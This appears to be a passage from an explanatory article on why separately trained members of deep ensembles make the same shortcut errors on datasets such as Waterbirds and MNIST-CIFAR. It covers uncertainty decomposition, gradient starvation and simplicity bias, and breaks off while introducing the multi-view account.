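# Why deep ensembles agree on shortcut errors, and training methods that make their members disagree

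## Ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, trained separately on the same data and used together. The members discussed here are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return a probability for every possible label. The ensemble's prediction is the average of those probabilities. Averaging usually improves accuracy. The amount of disagreement between members on an input is also used as a sign of how uncertain the prediction is, and so of whether a person should check it.

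In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this second use. Each network starts from its own random weights, sees the training examples in its own random order, and is trained with a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. The networks' predictions are then averaged. They recommended five members and trained each on the whole training set. Bagging, an older technique, trains each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made their ensembles worse. In the basic recipe, members differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

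The spread of the members' answers should reflect what the training data leave undetermined, which is the reason for trusting it as a measure of uncertainty. Many different networks can fit the same training set equally well. They will give roughly the same answer on inputs much like the training examples but can give different answers on unfamiliar ones, so separately trained members should disagree there. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe an ensemble as an average over "multiple models consistent with the training data".

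Their experiments supported the idea. They trained ensembles on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on images of letters in the same format. No digit label is right for a letter, so a good model should spread its probabilities widely. The averaged prediction became more spread out as they added members, and did so faster than under Monte Carlo dropout, a rival method that runs one network many times with random parts switched off. They found the same pattern with networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. In the letter experiment, the members agreed most on the letter "I", even though it has no correct digit label, apparently because it looks like the 1s they were trained on.

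In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared deep ensembles with two other methods on networks that stand in for slow simulations of airflow and car crashes. Engineers using such networks have to decide whether a new body shape warrants the full simulation. The researchers point out that ensemble disagreement does not explicitly compare the new input with the training inputs. It rises on unfamiliar inputs only if the members happen to respond differently there. If the members have converged on highly correlated solutions, the estimated uncertainty will be narrow even when their shared prediction is wrong.

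### Shortcut features and the datasets that contain them

Correlated mistakes are a particular danger when the training data contain a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in training but not when people use the model. The intended feature defines the label, so it still predicts it when people use the model. In a photograph of a duck, the duck is the intended feature and the pond behind it is a likely shortcut.

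Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds around this example. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs, pasted them onto backgrounds from another, and labelled each image simply "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes:

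| Group | Background points to | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | right label | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | wrong label | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | wrong label | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | right label | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

In the majority groups, the shortcut feature points to the right label, and in the minority groups it points to the wrong one. Waterbirds has 240 minority images among its 4,795 training images, so its spurious ratio, the share of examples on which shortcut and label agree, is 0.95 in training. The ratio is 0.5 in the test set.

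A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background would be right on 95% of new images drawn in the training proportions, on half of the balanced test set, and on none of the minority images. Average accuracy can hide this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut value the model handles worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Their average weights the groups by their training shares, so even total failure on waterbirds on land would lower it by only 1.2 points. The network classified essentially every training image correctly, including the minority images, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

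The 60.0% depends on the training settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%, and with a single pass through the data it gave 6.7%, while average accuracy stayed above 93% both times. A method that had access to the group of every training image reached 86.0% after a single pass. Comparisons between methods are safest when one team ran them under the same settings.

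Several other datasets will recur, and they differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) creates Waterbirds-CC by removing both minority groups from the Waterbirds training data, which leaves only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Bird and background are then completely correlated, so both fit the labels equally well. The paper creates CelebA-CC from CelebA in the same way.

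The full version of CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is blond or dark hair, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy under ordinary training, but 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. The test set has 180 blond men, so each image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

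Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made MNIST-CIFAR images by stacking a handwritten digit and a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) used this pairing and another in which the photographs show coats and dresses. In its test images the digit is random, so only the photograph indicates the label. The experimenters chose the photograph as the intended feature, and nothing in the training images identifies it as such.

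Two different datasets are called Colored-MNIST. In the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the label separates low digits from high ones, 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, and colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training environments but 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. Pagliardini and colleagues gave each of the ten digits its own colour in training, so that colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, and made colour random in the test.

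The task in Camelyon17 is to detect tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides from hospitals that supplied no training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that differences in staining account for most of the variation between hospitals in similar datasets. Nobody planted a shortcut, so there are no minority groups to score and researchers report average accuracy. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), training uses 302,436 patches from three hospitals and testing uses 85,054 patches from another, though these all come from ten slides.

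### Separating disagreement from noise

An ensemble's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous, like a photograph too blurred to show what the bird is, or the members may make confident but conflicting predictions. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, because more data of the same sort would not remove it. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, is about which model is right, and more or better data could remove it. An engineer deciding whether to collect more training examples, or which ones, needs to distinguish the two.

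The usual way to separate them starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ labels it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one label has probability 1, to 1 bit, when both have probability one half. Now let $p_m$ be the prediction of member $m$ out of $M$ on some input, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the members' predictions. Then

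$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much one would learn about the predicted label, on average, from being told which member made the prediction. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gave an early account of splitting a neural network's uncertainty this way and used the split to choose which data to collect. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the entropy version as widely applied, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026)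 still gives it in this form, with plain averages when the set of models is finite.

Take a photograph from the smallest Waterbirds group, a waterbird on land, and suppose five members give "landbird" the probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98. The average is 0.982, and its entropy is 0.130 bits. The members' own entropies are 0.081, 0.141, 0.194, 0.081 and 0.141 bits, with a mean of 0.128. The difference is about 0.002 bits. All five members are wrong, and the measured epistemic uncertainty is close to nil. The same arithmetic for some other ensembles looks like this:

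| Members' probabilities for "landbird" | Total entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.002 |
| 0.98, 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.859 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.604 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Two members that confidently contradict each other produce about 0.86 bits of disagreement, close to the maximum of 1. One member contradicting the other four in an ensemble of five still produces 0.60 bits, so an ensemble can flag an input without being evenly divided, as long as at least one member responds to the bird. Two members that both give even odds produce no disagreement because their predictions are identical, and the decomposition assigns all of their uncertainty to the input.

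The agreeing ensemble in the first row is realistic. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 3,498 (98.4%) show landbirds. A network that used only the background and matched the training frequencies exactly would give "landbird" a probability of 0.984 for every waterbird on land. Five such networks would be perfectly calibrated on data like the training data, and would produce almost exactly the average in the example, with zero disagreement.

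Mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another) from each member's prediction to the ensemble's. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement as the sum of these divergences, which for five members is five times the mutual information. Mutual information cannot exceed the total entropy, because it equals the total entropy minus the members' average entropy. When the averaged prediction is confident, disagreement must therefore be low, so low disagreement gives no additional reason to trust the prediction.

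Not everyone accepts that mutual information captures what "epistemic uncertainty" ought to mean. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) illustrates the dispute with a coin of unknown bias. On one view, uncertainty about the coin is greatest when every degree of bias is equally likely. On the other, it is greatest when the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Mutual information fits the second view, since it is 1 bit for the coin with identical faces and only about 0.28 bits for the coin whose bias could be anything. This is arguably the right behaviour for shortcut errors, because a bird classifier and a background classifier confidently give opposite answers on a minority image, as the two possible coins would. An ensemble containing both would therefore have high mutual information on that image.

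### From low disagreement to "the model knows"

People who act on a low disagreement score are relying on an argument that they rarely state. It is roughly as follows.

1. Each member fits the data: it is accurate on held-out examples drawn from the same source as the training set.
2. The members cover the hypotheses that fit the data. If two such hypotheses give different answers on an input, some members will give different answers there too.
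3. On this input, the members give nearly the same answer.
4. Therefore every hypothesis that fits the data gives nearly that answer on this input.
5. The correct rule is one of the hypotheses that fit the data.
6. Therefore the members' answer is correct, or as close to correct as the noise in the labels allows.

Engineers can check the first premise on held-out data, and the third is the measurement itself. The fifth is an assumption that sometimes fails. In Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored-MNIST, a classifier that identifies every digit correctly matches only 75% of the training labels, while one that uses only colour matches 80% or 90%. The correct rule therefore fits the training data worse than the shortcut does, and preferring it would go against the training evidence. In Waterbirds, a classifier that recognises the bird fits every group, so the fifth premise holds, as it does in Waterbirds-CC.

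The remaining premise, which is at issue throughout, is that the members cover the hypotheses that fit the data. Lee and colleagues define these hypotheses as all the predictors the network could represent whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, for a small number $\varepsilon$. All of these predictors do well on that distribution, so labelled examples from it give a learner no reason to prefer one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the learner should spread its beliefs as fully as possible over the whole set.

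Ensemble disagreement would not be a useful measure of uncertainty if the members covered every function that fits the training data. A large network can fit any training set and still give almost any answer on a new input, for instance by memorising exceptions. An ensemble that covered all these functions would disagree about nearly everything, so its disagreement would no longer single out the doubtful inputs. The members need to cover a much smaller set, such as rules that rest on recognisably different features. For Waterbirds-CC, that means at least one member that relies on the bird and one that relies on the background. Lee and colleagues narrow the set differently, by comparing predictors only through their answers on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Their method, DivDis, and the D-BAT method of Pagliardini and colleagues both train members to differ on such inputs, to produce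 coverage that ordinary training does not guarantee.

Interpreting high disagreement as uncertainty requires no such premise. If one member confidently predicts "landbird" and another confidently predicts "waterbird", at least one of them is wrong, however the ensemble was built. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the data determine the answer or only that the members share a bias. Networks do share a simplicity bias, in that training by gradient descent tends to make them rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore harder ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested that explicitly de-correlating the members' predictions might make ensembles more diverse.

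Early evidence on how often coverage fails is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary two-member ensemble had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% on Waterbirds-CC, where random guessing would give 50%. This suggests that both members tended to rely on the background, although accuracy does not measure how often they agreed. Wimmer and colleagues trained three-member ensembles on digits with a colour shortcut and found near-maximal disagreement on most images of a digit absent from training. They add that the members might equally all learn the same shortcut, which would leave no disagreement to detect.

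## Why separately trained networks choose the same feature

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order in which they see the training examples. They share the same data, architecture, loss and optimiser (the rule for updating weights in response to errors). If these shared factors determine which feature a network relies on, every member will rely on the same one.

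Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. Early in training, the largest changes therefore strengthen the feature that reduces the loss most easily, and which feature that is depends on the data and hardly at all on the seed. Once the network fits the training examples with that feature, little error remains to drive the learning of a harder one. We can therefore expect all the runs to end up relying on the easy feature.

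### A linear example

A model with two weights is enough to show each step. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. On every training example the shortcut feature equals $2y$ and the intended feature equals $y$, so the correlation is complete. Each member multiplies the features by weights $w_s$ and $w_i$ and adds the results. The sum is called a logit, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into a probability. Write $m$ for the logit of the true label, which is $2w_s + w_i$ on the training data. With the usual classification loss (cross-entropy, here $\log(1+e^{-m})$) and a step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

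$$\Delta(w_s, w_i) = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,(2, 1).$$

Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, $(2, 1)$, so the order of the examples makes no difference. The shortcut's weight grows twice as fast as the other feature's. Because the shortcut's values are also twice as large, its contribution to the logit grows four times as fast.

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at the start. By the time the weights reach $(3, 1.5)$, $m$ is 7.5 and the factor is 0.00055, so each step is about 900 times smaller than the first. With a very small learning rate, $m$ reaches 3.75 in about 2.5% of the time it takes to reach 7.5. In practice, training stops around this point. Continuing would make the model more confident but keep the weights in the same two-to-one ratio.

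On a minority input, the shortcut has the wrong sign and the logit for the true label is $-6 + 1.5 = -4.5$, so the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.989. Suppose differences in the random seed add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each final weight. The minority logit then varies between members with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and 95% of members give the wrong label a probability between 0.98 and 0.99. Their disagreement, measured by mutual information, is about 0.0004 bits.

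The same calculation for shortcuts of other sizes, always stopping at a logit of 7.5 on the training data, gives:

| Shortcut size (intended feature = 1) | Final weights (shortcut, intended) | True-label logit on minority inputs | Wrong-label probability, 95% of members | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00, 6.00 | +4.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 3.75, 3.75 | 0 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.004 |
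| 1.2 | 3.69, 3.07 | −1.4 | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 3.00, 1.50 | −4.5 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 1.76, 0.44 | −6.6 | above 0.99 | 0.0002 |

As the shortcut grows, the intended feature ends up with less weight, even though it predicts the label perfectly in every row. When the two features are the same size, a linear member splits its weight between them, so they cancel on minority inputs and the seed alone determines which label gets the higher probability. But each member then gives the two labels close to even odds, so almost all of the measured uncertainty is aleatoric. Members could contradict each other confidently only if each relied on one feature, as networks with hidden layers can.

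The example leaves out the minority images that most training sets contain. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a linear model trained on data that included some minority examples. The training set had 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the label itself, in both the training and test data. Another was a shortcut, ten times as large, that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and the remaining 298 were noise. The model reached 100% training accuracy but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

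The model had fitted the hundred or so minority training examples by memorising their noise. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. Puli and colleagues explain this by the fact that, on separable data, gradient descent approaches the smallest weights that give every example a logit of at least 1. A large shortcut needs only a small weight. Memorising a few exceptions also takes only small weights when there are many noise inputs, so the two together can be smaller overall than the large weight needed on the intended feature. They proved that this happens when the minority group is small enough, the shortcut large enough and the inputs numerous enough. This probably explains how a network can classify all 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set correctly and still fail on new ones. In the linear case, the solution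 that gradient descent approaches also depends only on the data, so different starting weights lead to the same rule.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) seems to conflict with this. It found that linear models were relatively unbiased towards easy features, and that adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation created the bias. But both features in its data were noisy and the classes overlapped, which leaves a linear model with one best pair of weights, whatever the scale of the inputs. Feature size affects a linear model when many weightings fit the data perfectly, as they do in the table and in Puli and colleagues' experiment. Deep networks showed the bias even when the other feature was more predictive, and it grew with depth, so the linear example probably understates the bias in deep networks.

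### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the term "gradient starvation" in 2018 for a related effect, in which the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) finds that a simplified network learns a rare feature more slowly as it gets better at detecting a frequent one.

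In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a general account. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

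Their explanation is that an example stops contributing to the gradient once the network classifies it confidently, whichever feature made that possible. To make this precise, they gave each feature a strength $s_j$, which reflects how strongly the network responds to it at the start, and wrote $z_j^*$ for the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0,$$

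which means that making the first feature stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to the second. The linear example behaves this way: as the shortcut grows from 1 to 4, the intended feature's weight falls from 3.75 to 0.44. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs in a simplified network when one feature is stronger than the other and the same examples contain both. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks.

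They also tested the explanation by replacing weight decay with a penalty on large logits, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the error vanishes. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary on the shifted points.

Starvation can be partial. In experiments reported in *Complexity Matters* (2024), stronger or simpler shortcuts slowed the learning of the intended feature, and separate parts of the network came to represent the two features. The network kept the shortcut even after fully learning the intended feature. A member can therefore represent the bird and still base its answer on the background. Ensemble disagreement depends only on the members' answers.

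### Ensembles with one easy feature, and with many

Shah and colleagues tested the consequence for ensembles directly, using artificial data in which they controlled how hard each feature was. In a "linear" input, a single threshold separates the two classes. In a "slab" input, the classes alternate in bands along the input's range, so a classifier needs four thresholds for five bands and six for seven. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows.

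Researchers tested which features a network used by shuffling one feature between examples and measuring how the predictions changed. When the data contained one linear input and many slab inputs, all perfectly predictive, shuffling the linear input reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the slab inputs at once changed nothing, even with 249 of them. When the researchers removed the linear input, the networks learned the slabs perfectly.

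The results were the same on MNIST-CIFAR, where four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Shuffling the photographs left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged, so the networks were just as confident when the photograph contradicted the digit.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear input, one three-band input and many noise inputs. After a few steps, the weights on the linear input are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the three-band input, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The three-band input is 0 for one class, and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability for the other, so its average is 0 for both. Because the network starts out nearly linear whatever the seed, and this input has no linear relationship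 with the label, the weights on it receive almost no gradient.

In the ensemble experiment, the easy feature was a linear input that carried no information about the label in half of the examples. A classifier that used only this input could reach 75% accuracy by getting the informative half right and guessing correctly on half of the rest. The other inputs were seven-band slabs without noise, and any one of them was enough to reach 100%. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all scored 75% on test data, no better than a single network. The members had all learned the linear input and misclassified the same examples, so averaging their predictions did not correct the errors.

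In the other half of the experiment, every input was a five-band slab, so all the features were equally simple and equally predictive. Networks trained from different seeds relied on different inputs. The researchers kept the training set small enough that a single network overfitted and scored about 75%. An ensemble of five gained about 15 percentage points, and an ensemble of ten gained about 20.

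Together, the two halves are strong evidence for the mechanism, because the same kind of network with the same source of randomness learned different features when those features were equally simple, and the same feature when one was clearly simpler. Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensembles improve accuracy in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. That remains a conjecture, because the ensemble experiment used only artificial data. They also measured accuracy and shared errors, not mutual information. Real images may contain features that are almost equally simple, and different seeds can then produce disagreement.

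### Training settings that change the feature

Shah and colleagues tried changing training settings other than the seed, and the networks still used the same feature. They tested four activation functions and three optimisers on two datasets, one with a linear input among seven-band slabs and one with a five-band slab among seven-band slabs. The optimisers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of examples, and two variants, Adam and RMSProp, which scale each weight's step separately. In all 24 combinations, shuffling the simplest feature brought the networks' ranking score to between 0.495 and 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. On the first dataset, the feature also stayed the same when they tried dropout, two strengths of weight decay, and two common ways of drawing the starting weights at scales from a tenth to ten times the usual one.

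Starting weights did matter when they were far from random. A network trained first on slabs alone, then on data that included a linear input, kept some of its reliance on the slabs but also began to use the linear input. When training started from an even mixture of the slab-trained weights and random ones, the network ended up using only the linear input. Ordinary seeds do not produce starting weights near those of the slab-trained network.

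Later work complicates the result for optimisers. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD with Adam on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. They measured worst-group accuracy in three ways:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Digit blacked out | 1.7 | 20.6 |
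| After refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0 | 84.7 |

Adam helped, but 14.2% is still far below the 50% that guessing would give, so both kinds of network mostly followed the digit. The last row shows that the networks had learned a lot about the photographs without using it, since a different output layer on the same network raised accuracy from under 1% to 71%. In an easier task, with a coloured patch as the shortcut and digits as the intended feature, accuracy after the researchers swapped the patch colours was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a method based on spectral dynamics can get networks to use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR.

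Changing the optimiser can reverse which feature networks choose. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with one bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. Muon is a newer optimiser that equalises update sizes across directions, so the network learns strong and weak features at the same time. SGD tends to learn them one at a time, strongest first. When the pixel and the digit pointed to different labels, networks trained with SGD more often followed the digit, and those trained with Muon more often followed the pixel. As the pixel was made brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon became the better choice.

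These results show that which feature is easiest to learn depends on both the data and the training procedure. All members of a standard ensemble use the same optimiser, so switching from SGD to Adam or Muon may move them all towards a different feature without making them differ from each other. Whether mixing architectures or training data would make them differ is a separate question.

### Group sizes, noise and the order of learning

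In the linear example, only the size of the shortcut mattered, because it always matched the label. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out how minority examples change the race. They analysed a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are the sum of an intended feature, a shortcut and noise. Early in training, the contributions of the two features to the output grow in proportion to

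$$\text{shortcut: } \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}}}{n}, \qquad \text{intended: } \|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

Here $\|v_s\|$ and $\|v_c\|$ are the sizes of the features, $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the class, and $n$ is the total. The shortcut value appears in $n_{\text{same}}$ examples of that class and $n_{\text{other}}$ examples of the other class. Minority examples cancel part of the shortcut's contribution, so the network learns it more slowly.

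By this formula, the background's imperfect match with the label slows its learning only slightly in Waterbirds. Land backgrounds appear with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, a difference of 3,442, against 3,682 landbirds in total. If the formula held exactly, the land background would need to be only 3.4% larger than the bird, in this sense of size, to be learned faster. Water backgrounds appear with 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, a difference of 873, against 1,113 waterbirds in total, so the water background would need to be about 13% larger. In Waterbirds-CC, the background matches the label perfectly, so the larger feature is learned faster however small the difference in size. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that features do not overlap, and in photographs they do. Experiments by Hermann and colleagues suggest that backgrounds have an advantage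 in size. They drew two coloured shapes in each image and found that a standard image network favoured the one covering more pixels, even when its colour was less predictive.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for very wide networks. The network learns the shortcut first if $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ measures how often the shortcut goes with the label. If we read $\alpha$ as the spurious ratio, then at a ratio of 0.95 the shortcut has to be about 11% stronger than the intended feature to be learned first. At 0.5, the network does not learn the shortcut first, however strong it is.

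A feature that is learned first may not dominate at the end of training. Yang and colleagues' second result covers the next phase of training and concerns each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, $R$, which is its noise divided by its size. Let $R_s$ be the ratio for the shortcut and $R_c$ the ratio for the intended feature. When the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the intended feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the intended feature's, this limit is 0.14. A uniform patch of colour varies much less between images than a bird's shape does, so the network can fit most of the data while hardly using the bird's shape. The theorem requires a small minority group and balanced classes, though the researchers found similar behaviour in experiments with unbalanced classes.

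Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, examined what happens after training has converged. They modelled the data as clusters of points and fitted a linear network with squared error. If the cluster centres are at right angles and a distance $\mu$ from the origin, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has magnitude

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\,\mu}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\,\mu^2},$$

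where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take $\mu = 1$, two majority clusters with 47.5% of the data each, and two minority clusters with 2.5% each. If the variance is zero, all four directions get a weight of 1 and group size has no effect. With a variance of 0.25, the majority directions get 0.66 and the minority directions 0.09. The imbalance between groups therefore matters at the end of training because the examples within each group differ.

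Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on shortcuts to gradient descent's preference for large margins, and showed that losses which discourage unequal margins reduce that reliance. Lim and colleagues showed that a preference for the majority feature can remain even when training controls the margins, so margins cannot be the only cause. The two groups may well have identified separate causes that act together, neither of which depends on the seed.

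### What "simple" means

Calling the chosen feature "simple" explains little unless we can identify the simple feature before training. Shah and colleagues' count of straight pieces works for artificial inputs, but the pieces needed to tell a duck from a sparrow are hard to count. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition that applies to any dataset. A network shows simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though the remaining directions contain enough information to classify accurately. The paper reports this pattern on Waterbirds and on a collection of everyday photographs. It also proves that, if one input separates the classes with a straight line and the others do not, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer relies on that input alone, under certain technical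 conditions. The theorem specifies the final network exactly, so changing the random seed does not change the result.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, distinguishes two other definitions, both based on the order of learning. In one, networks learn simple statistics first, such as the difference between the classes' averages, and more complicated patterns later. In the other, they learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper notes that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other, and raises the possibility that networks really favour patterns that are unusually frequent in their training data, which happen to be simple in both senses. If a shortcut covers 95% of the training set, it would be hard to tell whether networks favour it for its frequency or its simplicity.

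The most quantitative account comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts: the rule itself, which costs $L$ bits, and corrections for what the rule predicts badly, which cost $D$ bits per example on average. With $N$ training examples, the total is $L + ND$. A simple rule has a small $L$, which the researchers estimate from how few examples a network needs to learn it. The shortcut is cheaper to describe but needs more corrections, so the intended feature becomes the better choice only when $N$ exceeds

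$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{intended}}}.$$

They tested this on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a watermark, varying how predictive and how complex the features were. For each version, they calculated the dataset size at which the preferred feature should change, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes to find where it actually changed. The predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. More data did not always help. In some versions, networks first used the digit's shape but, with enough examples, switched to the complicated watermark, which was more predictive in training but unreliable elsewhere.

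In Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background, with predicted probabilities that match the training frequencies, needs about 0.24 bits of corrections per image, or roughly 1,170 bits for the whole training set. On this account, a network would prefer a perfect bird detector only if describing it took less than about 1,170 bits more than describing a background detector. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on other images reduces the number of bits needed to describe complex rules, which would make the switch to a bird detector easier. In Waterbirds-CC, a background classifier needs no corrections, so no amount of further data of the same kind would cause a switch.

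The account compares rules that use entirely separate features and predicts a sudden switch from one feature to the other. Marty and colleagues' networks instead changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the switch point. Small differences between runs are most likely to matter near that point, because the competing rules have almost the same overall score. Far from it, one feature scores clearly better for every member.

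## When different random seeds do produce disagreement

Averaging the predictions of ten copies of a standard image network, trained with different seeds, can raise accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) by about five percentage points, so the copies must sometimes disagree. This seems compatible with the claim that members agree on shortcut errors, because in experiments by Shah and colleagues, different seeds led to different features when no feature was clearly the simplest.

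### Features that are about equally easy

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed a theory of this case, known as the multi-view account. They trained ten copies of one network from different random seeds. All ten fitted the CIFAR-100 training set, and their test accuracy averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%, so the copies must have been wrong about different images.

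Their explanation is that most photographs contain several features, each enough to identify the label. A network can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, and only some camera angles hide one of these. Their simplest example has two labels with two features each. Both features of the right label appear in 80% of images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Every image also contains one of the other label's features at a tenth of full strength.

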